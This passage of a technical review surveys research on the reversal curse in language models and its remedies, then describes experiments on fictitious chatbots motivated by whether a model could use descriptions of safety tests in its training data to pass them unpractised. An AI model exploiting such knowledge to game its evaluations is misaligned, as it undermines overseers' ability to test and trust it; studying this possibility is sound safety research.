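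With suitable training, the models could answer "Who is the son of A?" with B more than 95% of the time, although no text had stated it. They had learned that "father" and "son" are inverses and could apply this to new people. But they did far worse when a question gave B and asked for A. They did about as badly with symmetric relations such as "friend", which have no separate inverse to learn. The gap nearly disappeared for people's jobs, which the training text stated in both orders.

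Training on "A is the father of B" strengthens the link from A to B. A question about A's son can use that link, but a question about B's father needs a link from B to A, which the training didn't create. A model can therefore fail at reversal without misunderstanding the relation. This explanation fits the table of scores well.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues extend their theorem to facts that share an entity. A one-layer model that learns "A → B" and "B → C" in separate sentences gives C no more than chance probability when asked directly what follows from A. Larger models fail similarly on invented couples and their birthplaces, although their many layers could in principle let them look up two facts in turn.

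### A failure of recall

A model may have learned a fact in both directions and still be unable to produce the answer when asked in the reverse direction. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue for this explanation in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, because models that fail to name a person from a description can often choose the right name from a list.

They fine-tuned chat models on Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, leaving out the group with facts in both orders. They then asked each question in an open format and in a multiple-choice format with three wrong options from the same group of people. The open score is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the response, so a wrong answer can score slightly above zero. Guessing would score 25% in multiple choice.

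The table gives average scores, as percentages, for Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters:

| Order in training | Question gives | Open, 8B | Open, 70B | Multiple choice, 8B | Multiple choice, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 94.4 | 94.8 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Name first | Description | 2.7 | 3.3 | 78.3 | 65.7 |
| Description first | Name | 4.9 | 5.5 | 28.1 | 24.1 |
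| Description first | Description | 86.1 | 95.8 | 31.4 | 26.7 |

The open scores show the usual reversal curse. But for name-first facts, both models chose the right name far more often than chance. Five other models with 7 to 13 billion parameters did similarly, scoring 64.8% to 75.4% on these questions.

The strangest result is in the last row. After learning that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne, a model could usually name him when asked who composed it. When asked the same question with four names to choose from, including his, its accuracy was close to chance.

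Lin, Fu and colleagues explain this with what they call a thinking bias, in which the models start from a name and recall what they know about that person. They asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer. Even when the question gave a description and the names appeared only as options, the written fact began with a name 70.5% to 97.4% of the time. For questions about real celebrities, put to the models without this fine-tuning, the range was 90.9% to 98.0%. In one case, a model wrote that Xavier Pendleton composed "Abyssal Melodies" and then chose him over Hawthorne.

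The researchers also measured how much each part of the prompt influenced the answer, by combining the model's attention weights with how strongly the loss depended on them. In the middle and later layers of two Llama 2 models, names had much more influence than descriptions, whether the names were in the question or among the options.

More training didn't remove the bias. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed near chance when the number of passes through the description-first facts increased from 3 to 20. Further training on multiple-choice questions about additional invented people, with or without written recall steps, helped the models answer new questions about those people but not questions about the original ones.

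The bias explains the pattern in the table, but it also weakens the argument that models have learned the facts in both directions. For name-first facts, a model could find the right answer by checking each option in the forward direction, as in the multiple-choice test of Calderon and colleagues. For description-first facts, starting from the names doesn't help, because the model learned only to get from the description to the name. One would expect this pattern if models store facts in one direction and start from names.

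Lin, Fu and colleagues acknowledge that models might instead choose the name that appeared most often with the description in training. They reply that this should work equally well for description-first facts, but it doesn't. The failure on description-first facts is also evidence against storage in both directions. If the model had linked Hawthorne to his symphony both ways, it should have been able to recall the symphony from his name.

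Allen-Zhu and Li's results on inverse search are also hard to reconcile with a pure failure of recall. Their models' accuracy stayed close to zero even after training on the task with 50,000 other people, which should have taught them to retrieve any reverse links they had stored.

The recall account is still partly right. Whether a model can use a fact depends on the cues in the prompt, and a list of options or a chain of thought can supply a name from which the model can retrieve the fact. The account is therefore a good description of how models sometimes get around the reversal curse, but a less convincing explanation of its cause.

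### A failure of binding

A person who learns that Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone, and later hears about Mary Stone, understands that she is the same woman. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suggest that transformers fail to make this connection. In cognitive science, the binding problem is the question of how a brain or an artificial network combines information from different places into a single concept.

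Their main evidence is that ordinary transformers can learn to reverse facts if each entity has its own ready-made vector. They invented facts using six pairs of inverse relations. The model saw facts about some entities in both directions, so that it could learn the rules, and facts about other entities in only one random direction. They then tested it on the missing direction. The model received each entity as a single vector, rather than as a name made of several tokens, and chose its answer from the full set of entities and relations.

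The researchers scored each answer by the reciprocal of its rank in the model's list, so first place counted as 1 and second place as 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.975 for models with 1 to 18 layers. Scores generally rose as the number of entities in the two-way facts grew from 2,500 to 100,000, and depth made little difference. Training was very long, at up to three million steps, but used the standard loss and no reversed versions of the test facts.

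This seems to contradict the theorem of Zhu, Huang and colleagues, since even one-layer models succeeded. The results probably differ because the theorem's assumptions prevent the model from using the relation, whereas Wang and Sun's model can learn what it means for two relations to be inverses. Next-token training alone evidently doesn't rule out reversal.

The success disappeared when Wang and Sun gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname. Ten entities shared each token. Standard transformers scored 0.0% on the missing directions, whatever their depth, and using the same vectors for input and output tokens didn't help. The researchers propose two reasons for the failure.

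One proposed explanation is inconsistency between a model's representations of the same entity. When a model reads "Mary Stone", its lower layers combine the tokens into a representation of her. When it predicts "Mary Stone" as an answer, its upper layers form a representation used to produce the name. Ordinary training doesn't require the two representations to match, so what the model learns about her in one role may be unavailable in the other. The same mismatch could explain why models struggle with two-hop questions, where a bridge entity connects the two facts.

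The other reason is entanglement, in which learning about one entity disturbs what the model stores about another. Suppose a layer represents entities a and b with activations α and β in its hidden units. If the loss is L and the step size is η, one training step on both changes the representation of a by

Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b

The first term is the change that would improve predictions about a. The second term comes from b, and its size depends on how much the activations of a and b overlap. If ‖α‖² is 1 and α·β is 0.3, then a also moves by 30% of the step meant for b. The activations for two people called Daphne may overlap only because of their shared name. Wang and Sun argue that the interference builds up over successive layers.

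Ma and colleagues' results fit the idea that names make reverse questions harder. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on their identity statements and tested it on names of different lengths. It correctly answered nearly 100% of reverse questions when each name was a one-token number, about 50% with two-token names such as Sophia, and 10% with three-token names such as Catalina. They leave the cause for future work, but longer answers are also harder to produce exactly, which could explain part of the difference.

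### An architecture that predicts concepts

To remove the inconsistency, Wang and Sun built a model that predicts a representation of the answer instead of its words. They based it on the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. The model works as follows:

1. A recognition module reads each name and turns it into a vector.
2. A semantic module takes the vectors for the subject and the relation and predicts a vector for the answer.
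3. Training moves the prediction closer to the recognition module's vector for the correct entity, and away from its vectors for other entities in the same batch.

The recognition module now represents Mary Stone the same way whether she is the subject or the answer. This change alone let the model answer many of the missing reverse questions, which no ordinary transformer in the study had done once entities had names.

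Entanglement still limited performance, which fell with more layers and fell further when more entities shared each first name or surname. With 20 entities sharing each token, some of the deeper models scored almost zero. Widening the model from 768 to 1,280 dimensions helped only a little.

Replacing the recognition module's last standard layer with a memory layer produced a much larger improvement. A memory layer is very wide, but only a few of its units are active at a time, so each name can have practically its own entry. The memory layer had about as many effective parameters as the two wide transformer layers it outperformed (61.4 million against 61.1 million), so extra capacity doesn't explain the gain. Memory layers didn't help an ordinary transformer, however, which suggests that inconsistency is the more basic obstacle.

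Wang and Sun also showed a use for reversal in arithmetic. If a model learns from separate statements that X equals 5, Y equals 3, and X plus Y equals Z, it has to get from "8 equals Z" to "Z equals 8" to store the value of Z. On problems with roughly 400 to 6,500 such facts, their model did better than o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had all the facts in their prompts and could reason in writing. Those were general models that newer ones have since replaced, while Wang and Sun trained theirs specifically for this kind of problem, so the result is better evidence that reversal is useful than that their approach is the best way to do arithmetic.

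The design can't yet replace a language model. The researchers had to decide in advance where in the network the concepts would be, and the memory layer relies on every name belonging to exactly one entity. They acknowledge that having several names for an entity would hinder learning. The test facts are also far tidier than ordinary text.

### Predictions for larger models

The flat results for GPT-3 are consistent with all three explanations, so they don't rule any of them out. If the cause is asymmetric weights, extra parameters shouldn't help, because a larger model still receives no training on the missing direction. Greater width might even reduce the small accidental benefit to the reverse direction, because random vectors overlap less when they have more dimensions.

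The binding account instead predicts that a wider model will do slightly better, because less overlap between entities should reduce entanglement, and that a deeper model will do worse. Wang and Sun saw this pattern only in models that already represented entities consistently, and their ordinary transformers scored zero at every depth. Developers usually increase width and depth together, which would make the two effects hard to separate in commercial models.

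If recall is the problem, larger models should store more facts without getting much better at recalling them in reverse. Calderon and colleagues report something like this for Google's Gemma 3 family. The share of facts that the models hadn't stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. The share they had stored but couldn't recall without thinking rose as high as 40%, although that figure includes failures in both directions. Lin, Fu and colleagues' results changed little between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, in either question format.

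### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations differ mainly on what a model has stored after it learns a fact in one order. In the recall account, the reverse link exists but is hard to use, while in the asymmetric-weights account it doesn't exist. In the binding account, a model could work out the reverse from the forward fact and a general rule if it recognised the entity in both roles.

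Berglund and colleagues' log-probability tests already count against a stored reverse link, since even a weak link should have made the correct name somewhat more likely than a random one. A more direct test would repeat the multiple-choice experiment while preventing the model from recalling facts from the names in the options. Researchers could do this by replacing the model's internal states at those names with states from a model that never learned the facts. If accuracy on facts learned name-first fell to chance, the models had been recalling the description from each name and matching it to the question. If accuracy stayed well above chance, they must have stored something that leads from the description to the name.

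To test the binding account, researchers could train a pretrained model to represent an entity in the same way as a subject and as an answer, without showing it the reversed test facts. They would also need to train it on other facts in both orders, so that it could learn the rule for reversing them. If the model then answered the reverse queries correctly, the missing connection between the two roles would be a large part of the problem. If it had learned the rule and represented the entities consistently but still failed, that would favour an explanation based on separate links in each direction. Shi's LEGIBLE method does something similar for two-hop questions, but it works with entities learned in pretraining.

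A model that can answer in both directions may still store each direction as a separate fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues studied models that had learned to answer both ways through masked training, in which a model practises filling in hidden words. They found that a model's internal state just before it answered a forward query was far from its state just before it answered the corresponding reverse query. They then subtracted one state from the other and trained a simple classifier to tell whether the difference came from a fact and its reverse or from two unrelated facts. For Gemma 3 4B, the classifier couldn't do so.

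These models seem to have stored each fact and its reverse separately, although a linear classifier could miss a more complicated connection. The same analysis could be applied to Wang and Sun's model, which has consistent representations. If a fact and its reverse were closely linked in that model, but not in models that had learned each direction separately, that would be good evidence that binding changes how a model stores a fact as well as which questions it can answer.

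## Training changes that let models answer in reverse

Researchers have got models much smaller than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to answer in reverse by changing the training text or what the model has to predict. Ordinary fine-tuning on facts in one order failed even with GPT-3, which suggests that small size is not what causes the failure. Some of the changes train the model on the reverse order too, which shows that a model can store facts in that order. If a change leaves the reverse order out, a model that answers correctly must have generalised.

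### Reversing the text but not the names

The most direct remedy is to train on text backwards as well as forwards. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, kept the usual model and loss but added a reversed copy of each training text. The copies can take several forms, shown here with a shortened version of their example:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
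| Original | Cruise was born in Syracuse, New York, to Mary Lee Pfeiffer |
| Every word reversed | Pfeiffer Lee Mary to York New Syracuse in born was Cruise |
| Names kept whole | Mary Lee Pfeiffer to Syracuse, New York in born was Cruise |

When the text is reversed but names are kept whole, the model has to predict "Cruise" after reading "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", so the loss now includes a term for predicting the son from the mother. Reversing the order of all the words also puts the mother first, but as "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", which no ordinary question contains. A third version cuts the text into chunks of random length and reverses the order of the chunks, so the names don't have to be identified.

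Golovneva and colleagues first tested this on invented pairs of names made of code words. The training data had every pair in the forward order and half of them in reverse, and the test asked for the other half in reverse. These are the accuracies, as percentages:

| Training text | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Plus every word reversed | 95.8 | 16.9 | 2.0 |
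| Plus names kept whole | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Plus random chunks of up to three words | 100.0 | 100.0 | 79.2 |
| Plus random chunks of up to five words | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The method also solved most of the inverse search problem in the synthetic biographies. Given all six attributes, models trained in the ordinary way never produced the person's full name. Models trained on reversed text produced it 99.0% of the time when the reversal kept names whole, and 99.8% when it used random chunks. Given only the birth date, the reversal-trained models still scored about zero. In a reversed biography the name comes after all the other attributes, so the model learns to predict it from all of them together and gets little practice at predicting it from one.

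A seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 model fine-tuned on name-first facts about invented celebrities identified the person from the description 0.0% of the time after ordinary training, 89.7% with names kept whole and 99.0% with random chunks. Producing a description from a name was harder. Keeping names whole still scrambles the description, so it raised accuracy only from 4.0% to 6.0%, while random chunks raised it to 70.0%. With random chunks, a 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 96.3% when producing names and 70.7% when producing descriptions, so a fivefold difference in size mattered far less than the change in the text.

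The effect was much weaker in the most realistic test, which used reversal during pretraining. Golovneva and colleagues trained one 1.4-billion-parameter model on two trillion tokens of ordinary text, and another on one trillion tokens read in both directions, which takes the same amount of computation. Given the name of a celebrity's parent and ten attempts, the first model named the celebrity 3.9% of the time and the second 10.4%. Only 5% of the reversed text kept names whole, because finding the names in so much text takes a lot of computation. A model this small also knows few celebrities' parents.

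Reverse training had little effect on other abilities. On nine standard benchmarks, a model pretrained with random-chunk reversal averaged 48.8%, against 49.4% for the model trained on twice as much ordinary text. A model trained on the same text once, forward only, averaged 47.5%. Training in both directions might therefore help a developer who is short of text, but new text would be slightly better if the limit is computing power.

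### Letting the model write the reversed facts

A model can usually reverse a fact given in its prompt, so it can write its own reversed training sentences. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues tried this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*.

The researchers first repeated the experiment on invented celebrities. After fine-tuning, they compared the probability the model gave the correct name with the probabilities it gave three wrong names. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, but the model's accuracy was close to zero because it always gave higher probabilities to names it had seen after a description in training. GPT-3 probably had the same bias. When the researchers instead put the whole training set in the prompt, Gemini was right almost every time.

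They then had a model draw inferences from the training set before fine-tuning. In one prompt, they asked it to rephrase and reverse a single sentence, with examples such as turning "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips". In another, they supplied the whole training set and asked what followed from one document when combined with the rest. Fine-tuning on the original text plus these inferences raised accuracy on reverse queries nearly to the level the model reached with the whole training set in its prompt.

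This method doesn't break the curse by the standard that Berglund and colleagues set, since the model has now seen the facts in both orders. It does show that nobody has to supply new information. A model can deduce the reversed fact from the original when the original is in the prompt, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't include that step. The method requires extra computation, and someone has to decide which kinds of inference to ask for. Lampinen and colleagues tested it on only one model.

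They also found an exception to the curse in one of their datasets, which describes 110 categories of animals and objects. The relationships match the real world, but invented words replace the real ones. Fine-tuning on the original text alone gave better than chance accuracy on reversals. Suppose the training text states that birds include eagles, and the test asks what eagles are. If another document mentions that eagles have wings, the model may get from eagles to birds by association, without reversing the first statement.

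Adding inferences, or putting the text in the prompt, still worked substantially better. But the exception suggests that tests on isolated invented facts may exaggerate how often a model will fail on ordinary knowledge, since most real facts are connected to many others, while Daphne Barrington is linked only to one film.

### Adding statements with no new facts

The identity bridge of Ma and colleagues leaves the reversed facts out of the training data. Their one-layer proof, described in the previous section, adds statements of the form "A is A" and "B is B". The obvious way to put this into English is "The name of Alice is Alice", but a Llama model with one billion parameters never learned to answer reverse queries from such sentences. The version that worked has these questions and answers for each of 100 randomly matched couples:

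- The name of Alice's husband is? Bob. (The training data repeats this six times.)
- The wife of Alice's husband is? Alice.
- The name of Bob is? Bob.

The test question was "The wife of Bob is?" After training on the forward facts alone, the model never answered correctly. After training that included the added statements, it was right about half the time, and it did about as well on questions about parents and children.

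This wording turns reversal into a kind of inference that is easier for models. A model that learns that John and Mike both live in Japan, and that John speaks Japanese, may infer that Mike does too because they share a property. In the couples data, "Alice's husband" and "Bob" share the property of having the name Bob, and the model learns that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice. It can then infer in the same way that Bob's wife is Alice. Ma and colleagues prove that the two problems are equivalent in their one-layer model.

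No training example has Bob in the question and Alice as the answer, so the model must be generalising. But the added data does carry some information, despite its "A is A" form, because it trains the model to answer "Alice" to a question about a wife, which the forward facts never do.

The method is also fragile. The model first learns the shortcut of repeating the name in the question, so it answers that Bob's wife is Bob. It does this almost every time early in training, then about 10% of the time, then slowly more often again. Success also depends on weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training. Accuracy was 12% with weight decay set to 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45.

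A success rate of 50% on 100 couples shows that an autoregressive model can learn a fact in one order, with the standard loss and no reversed text, and still answer in the other order, though this result falls short of a practical cure.

### Filling in hidden words

Another approach, masked training, changes the training objective so that the model has to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. If the training program hides the name in the sentence about Daphne Barrington, the model has to predict it from her film. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) had already attributed the curse partly to the training objective.

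Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, put this in more general terms. A model could predict the tokens of a text in any order, and for a text of D tokens there are D! orders (six for three tokens, 24 for four). The laws of probability require every order to give the text the same total probability. With two tokens,

P(first) × P(second | first) = P(second) × P(first | second)

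Ordinary training teaches a model to predict each token only from the tokens before it, so the model can give the same text a different probability when it predicts the tokens in another order. Kitouni and colleagues call this mismatch the factorization curse and treat the reversal curse as one case of it.

They tested several objectives on invented pairs of keys and values, each several tokens long. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

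| Training | Value from key | Key from value |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 100 | 0 |
| The same, plus text with every token reversed | 100 | 0 |
| Hiding a fixed share of tokens | 21 | 22 |
| Hiding a random share of tokens | 100 | 100 |

Hiding a fixed share of the text, such as 15%, favors neither direction but works badly in both. It often leaves part of a long name visible, so the model can complete the name without using the rest of the sentence. Varying the share from almost nothing to almost everything gives the model some practice at predicting any part of the text from any other part.

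Hiding random shares of the words during training gives a model practice that reverse training doesn't. In a set of 10,000 synthetic biographies, a model trained this way found the full name from the birth date alone 68% of the time. Training on reversed text had failed at this task with a larger set. But the model learned to answer in reverse slowly. Its reverse accuracy kept improving long after its forward accuracy had reached 100%, probably because any particular combination of hidden and visible words seldom comes up.

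Results on real text were less impressive. After training on Wikipedia passages, a 100-million-parameter model with random masking answered 11% of forward questions and 7.9% of reverse ones correctly, while an ordinary model of the same size scored 14% and 4.3%. Mistral 7B, fine-tuned in the ordinary way, scored 21% and 5.2%, and its reverse score had been about the same at the start of fine-tuning. Kitouni and colleagues conclude that scale can't solve the problem. They tested only one large model, Mistral, so their own evidence is limited, but it agrees with the flat results for GPT-3.

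Training in both directions can also make a model reverse relations it shouldn't. Kitouni and colleagues trained models on chains in which A leads to B and B leads to C, then asked what B leads to or what leads to B. When a model also trained on reversed text that kept names whole but wasn't marked as reversed, it confused the two questions 44% of the time. Marking the reversed text removed these errors, and training with random masking didn't cause them.

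### Which predictions matter

Masked training lets a model use the words on both sides of a gap and also makes it predict words that come early in a sentence. Coda-Forno and colleagues separated these two effects.

They compared two kinds of masked training. One used BERT-Large, a 340-million-parameter model built to fill gaps. The other used Gemma 3 4B, which is autoregressive. Gemma first read a copy of the sentence with some words hidden and then predicted the complete sentence token by token. For a dataset of symbolic facts, the researchers trained small models from scratch instead. In all the datasets, some facts appeared in both directions and the test facts only in the forward one. These are the percentages of correct answers to reverse queries:

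| Dataset | Filling gaps | Masked copy, then full sentence | First-named entity never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic facts | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Comparisons of nonsense creatures | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

The last column shows that models failed completely if training never hid the first-named entity, even though they still saw text on both sides of the other gaps. On the symbolic facts, hiding that entity was almost enough by itself for the autoregressive model. The gap-filling model learned reliably only if training hid each entity at some point.

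These models therefore succeed because their training includes the missing prediction. They seem to store the two directions as separate entries, as the previous section described for Gemma 3 4B. In BERT-Large, too, a fact and its reverse were mostly no easier to recognise as a pair than two different facts about the same entity.

Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that reversal requires this practice, which is true of the methods they tested but probably not of every model. In the experiments behind the binding account, ordinary transformers answered reverse queries without this practice when each entity had its own vector. Ma and colleagues did train their model to answer "Alice", but never in response to a question about Bob.

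### Diffusion language models

Masked diffusion models take this kind of training furthest. They train on text with a random share of the tokens hidden, and they generate text by filling in a row of blanks over several steps. In theory, they should have no preferred direction.

Jeon and colleagues point out a gap in this argument. For the sentence "Power is Knowledge", masked training teaches a model to fill the blank in "(blank) is Knowledge", but the reverse query is "Knowledge is (blank)". In both cases the model must produce "Power" from "Knowledge", but the two words have swapped places, and the training objective doesn't guarantee that learning to fill the first blank will help with the second.

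Their explanation is that the model stores the association separately from the positions of the words. They analyse a one-layer model in which a visible token B at position j contributes this amount to the score of A at a blank in position i:

α(i, j) × Y(A, B)

Y(A, B) measures how strongly B suggests A, wherever the two words are. The attention weight α(i, j) determines how much the blank attends to the word at position j. When the model trains on "(blank) is Knowledge", the gradient always raises Y(Power, Knowledge). The reverse query uses the same Y with a different α, so this increase helps as long as the blank still attends to "Knowledge" in its new position. An autoregressive model that reads "Power" and predicts "Knowledge" raises Y(Knowledge, Power) instead, which doesn't help the reverse query.

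How a masked model represents position partly determines whether the blank attends to the right word. Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer masked models on ten-token sequences in forward order only and tested them in reverse. Accuracy was 11.5% when the model added a learned position vector to each token. It was 43.1% with RoPE, the most common method in current language models, and 99.8% with ALiBi, which only adjusts attention according to distance. The corresponding autoregressive model scored 0.0%. The three masked models had the same objective and data, so the objective alone doesn't determine whether a model can reverse what it learns.

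The researchers also fine-tuned larger models on facts in one direction. LLaDA, with eight billion parameters, and Dream, with seven billion, are diffusion models, and the other three are autoregressive. The table gives accuracy on reverse queries, as percentages:

| Facts | LLaDA | Dream | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent first, asked for the parent | 48.3 | 50.0 | 15.9 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
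| Child first, asked for the child | 43.7 | 54.0 | 6.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| General facts from the T-REx dataset | 81.5 | 35.0 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

The two Qwen models had learned these facts, scoring between 89% and 100% in the trained direction. The families come from Berglund and colleagues' work on real celebrities, so some correct answers may come from pretraining, but the difference between the two kinds of model is still large. Dream's developers converted it from an autoregressive model, which Jeon and colleagues suggest may be why its results are less consistent.

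The diffusion models still did worse in reverse than in the trained direction. He, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *DiffER*, from similar results, that these models have the reversal curse too. They trained LLaDA on statements and questions that give a child (A) and ask for the parent (B). The model then answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92.0% of the time, but "Who is B's child?" only 46.7% of the time and "Whose parent is B?" 24.9%.

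Direction only partly explains these low scores. LLaDA also got only 24.5% on "Whose child is A?", which gives the child and asks for the parent, as in training. It did better on a reverse query with familiar wording than on a forward query with unfamiliar wording. Much of what looks like a failure to reverse may be a failure to recognise the relation when it is phrased differently. The theory of Jeon and colleagues doesn't cover this, since it explains how a model reuses an association, not how it learns that "parent" and "child" are inverses.

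A remedy proposed by He and colleagues hides whole names at once, adds some facts in both orders and trains the model to fill in the inverse relation. It raised the two reverse scores only to 49.8% and 26.3%. The added data stated 200 of the 1,513 facts in reverse, and if the test included those facts, they could account for gains of this size.

### How much data and how large a model

To reverse "A is the father of B", a model must have learned that "father" and "son" are inverses. Zhu, Liu and colleagues measured how much training this takes, using GPT-2-style models and the invented families described in the previous section. After training, they gave the models a sentence about new people, such as "A is the father of B", and had them complete "B is the son of".

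A 12-layer model trained on up to about 2,000 families almost always failed. Beyond that, accuracy rose sharply, and with 10,000 families it reached 95% for inverse relations and 97% for symmetric ones such as "friend". Those scores came from training on ten differently worded passages about each family. With only one passage per family, the model scored 13.5% on inverse relations. It needed more than 20,000 families to answer questions rather than complete sentences, and its accuracy on questions reached about 85%.

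With enough data, models with only two or three layers scored about 85% on the completion test, while a one-layer model scored only about 10%. A pretrained GPT-2 still needed examples. Its accuracy on inverse relations was 6% with no further training, 38% after training on 30,000 families and 99% after 50,000. It needed even more examples to learn a two-step rule, that a father's father is a grandfather. Accuracy on that rule was near zero with 50,000 families and 48% with 100,000.

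These tests put the fact in the prompt, and the researchers acknowledge that a model might pass by matching the names without understanding the relation. By contrast, when the 12-layer model had to recall facts from its weights, it got worse at inferring "B is the son of A" from a stored "A is the father of B" as it had more families to memorise. At 200,000 families it was right less than 5% of the time, even when the question kept the trained order. Adding layers restored much of this accuracy. Size therefore affects how many facts a model can store and use, while the number and variety of examples largely determine whether it learns the rule.

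Neither removed the gap between forward and reverse queries about stored facts. A diffusion model trained on the same data had almost no gap, and if anything did slightly better in reverse. Zhu, Liu and colleagues compared the two directions in autoregressive models at only one depth, so their study can't show whether the gap would narrow in a larger model.

The reversal curse therefore holds at every scale only in a limited sense. Autoregressive language models fine-tuned in the ordinary way on isolated facts in one order have failed to produce the first-named entity from the second at every size tested, from the smallest GPT-3 to the largest. Adding parameters doesn't make up for the lack of training in the reverse order. But models with one layer or one billion parameters can answer in reverse after suitable training.

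The failure comes from combining next-token prediction with training text in a single order. Changing either can be enough to fix it, so results on model size are a poor guide to any model whose developers have rewritten or expanded its training text. Most of the successful remedies involved models with eight billion parameters or fewer. The exception was Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose size Google hasn't disclosed, and the remedy there required only sentences that a model could write for itself.

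## Fictitious chatbots: from a name or a maker to a behaviour

In the experiments so far, a model had to answer a question about a fact. Berglund and colleagues set a harder task in *Taken out of context*. They trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots, then checked whether the models would behave as described. Pretraining text may include papers about the safety tests a model will later face, and the researchers wanted to know whether a model could use a description of a test to pass it without ever having practised it.

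The work dates from 2023 and uses GPT-3 and Llama-1, so its scores are weak evidence about current models. It is relevant here mainly because performance improved with size in the same GPT-3 family that showed no improvement on reversal.

### Seven chatbots and no examples

The fine-tuning text describes how each chatbot answers but includes no example answers. Pangolin, for example, answers in German, and Aardvark answers with a country's international calling code. For Pangolin, the standard test prompt contains the chatbot's name and an input such as "What's the weather like?", and ends with "Pangolin:" for the model to continue. "Es ist sonnig" would be a correct continuation. The researchers asked 100 questions for each of seven chatbots and averaged the seven scores.

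In Experiment 1a, the researchers fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 300 copies of a single sentence about each chatbot. The model scored at most 6%, and one pass through the data worked better than five. It had scored 2% before fine-tuning, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the automatic grading of one task.

For Experiment 1b, they replaced the copies with paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". They wrote five versions of each description by hand, had ChatGPT produce more until they had 300, and checked that none contained an example of the behaviour. GPT-3 now scored 17%.

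They also added three more chatbots that the training text both describes and demonstrates, with 50 demonstrations each, to teach the model that a chatbot's description predicts what it will write. With copied descriptions, these demonstrations didn't raise accuracy above the 2% baseline. Accuracy exceeded the baseline when just 10% of the descriptions were paraphrases. With 300 paraphrases and the demonstrations together, GPT-3 reached 37%. Adding ordinary web text until it made up 80% of the training data lowered accuracy only modestly.

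It isn't clear why paraphrases help so much, and the researchers left the question for future work. At least for this test, variety of wording seems a better explanation than variety of order. Evans (2023) said in a talk, *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, that a model won't really internalise a fact unless the training text gives it in several orders. The paraphrases do vary the order, since "Want German? Talk to Pangolin" puts the behaviour first. But the test gives the name and asks for the behaviour, and a sentence such as "The Pangolin AI replies in German" already has that order. In the experiment on invented celebrities, every paraphrase of a test fact kept the original order, and models still learned to answer in that order.

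### Reciting a description and acting on it

A model can fail this test because it doesn't recall what Pangolin does, or because it recalls this but still answers in English. To distinguish the two, Berglund and colleagues also asked the models to state each chatbot's task, using 50 prompts that were not in the training data. With enough paraphrases, even the smallest GPT-3 model recalled the descriptions as well as the largest, though larger models needed less data to do so.

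Acting on the descriptions was much harder for small models. The table gives the percentage accuracy for each chatbot after training on paraphrases and demonstrations. Scores for single chatbots are rounded to the nearest ten.

| Chatbot | Described behaviour | 350 million | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Says "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 60 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
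| Raccoon | Gives the opposite of an adjective | 0 | 0 | 40 | 70 |
| Aardvark | Gives a country's calling code | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Narwhal | Says whether a text is positive or negative | 10 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Kakapo | Picks out the name in a text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Pangolin | Answers in German | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Albatross | Answers incorrectly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | | 10 | 14 | 29 | 37 |

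Quokka is a special case because its behaviour is a fixed phrase that appears in the descriptions, so the model can pass by reciting part of its training text. Quokka accounts for nearly all of the smallest model's score. Without it, the averages for the four sizes would be about 2%, 2%, 18% and 25%, which is a clearer improvement with size than the overall averages show.

Quokka also makes the 17% from paraphrases alone harder to interpret. A model that produced Quokka's phrase every time and failed at everything else would score one in seven, or 14%. The scores for single chatbots come from models that had also trained on demonstrations, so they don't show how much of the 17% was recitation.

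The evidence on size is weaker for Llama-1. With the same prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 22% and the 13-billion-parameter model 23%. Without Quokka, the smaller model did slightly better, at 13% against 11%. The GPT-3 trend is better supported, because the researchers found it again on a separate set of tasks that excluded Quokka's.

The largest GPT-3 scored between 5% and 42%, depending on which of seven prompt formats was used. The best format was the one used in the demonstrations, which encourages the model to write a thought first, such as that it must respond in German. However, prompts that sometimes led to written thoughts showed no significant advantage overall. Adding a worked example from one of the demonstrated chatbots was meant to help, but it cut accuracy from 34% to 8% in one format and from 19% to 5% in another.

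A larger model might also do better because it is better at the tasks, for instance because it knows more calling codes. To check this, the researchers put each description in the prompt, after some examples of following unrelated instructions. Models of every size did better this way than from memory, and these scores also rose with model size. The gap between the two conditions widened between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

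Evans concluded in the same talk that, after roughly allowing for this, out-of-context performance "does not improve very much with scale", though he wanted a more rigorous way to measure it. Larger models do act on stored descriptions better, as the table shows, but much of the improvement may come from carrying out a task better once they have recalled it. The table is therefore weaker evidence that larger models are better at finding the right description and connecting it to the prompt.

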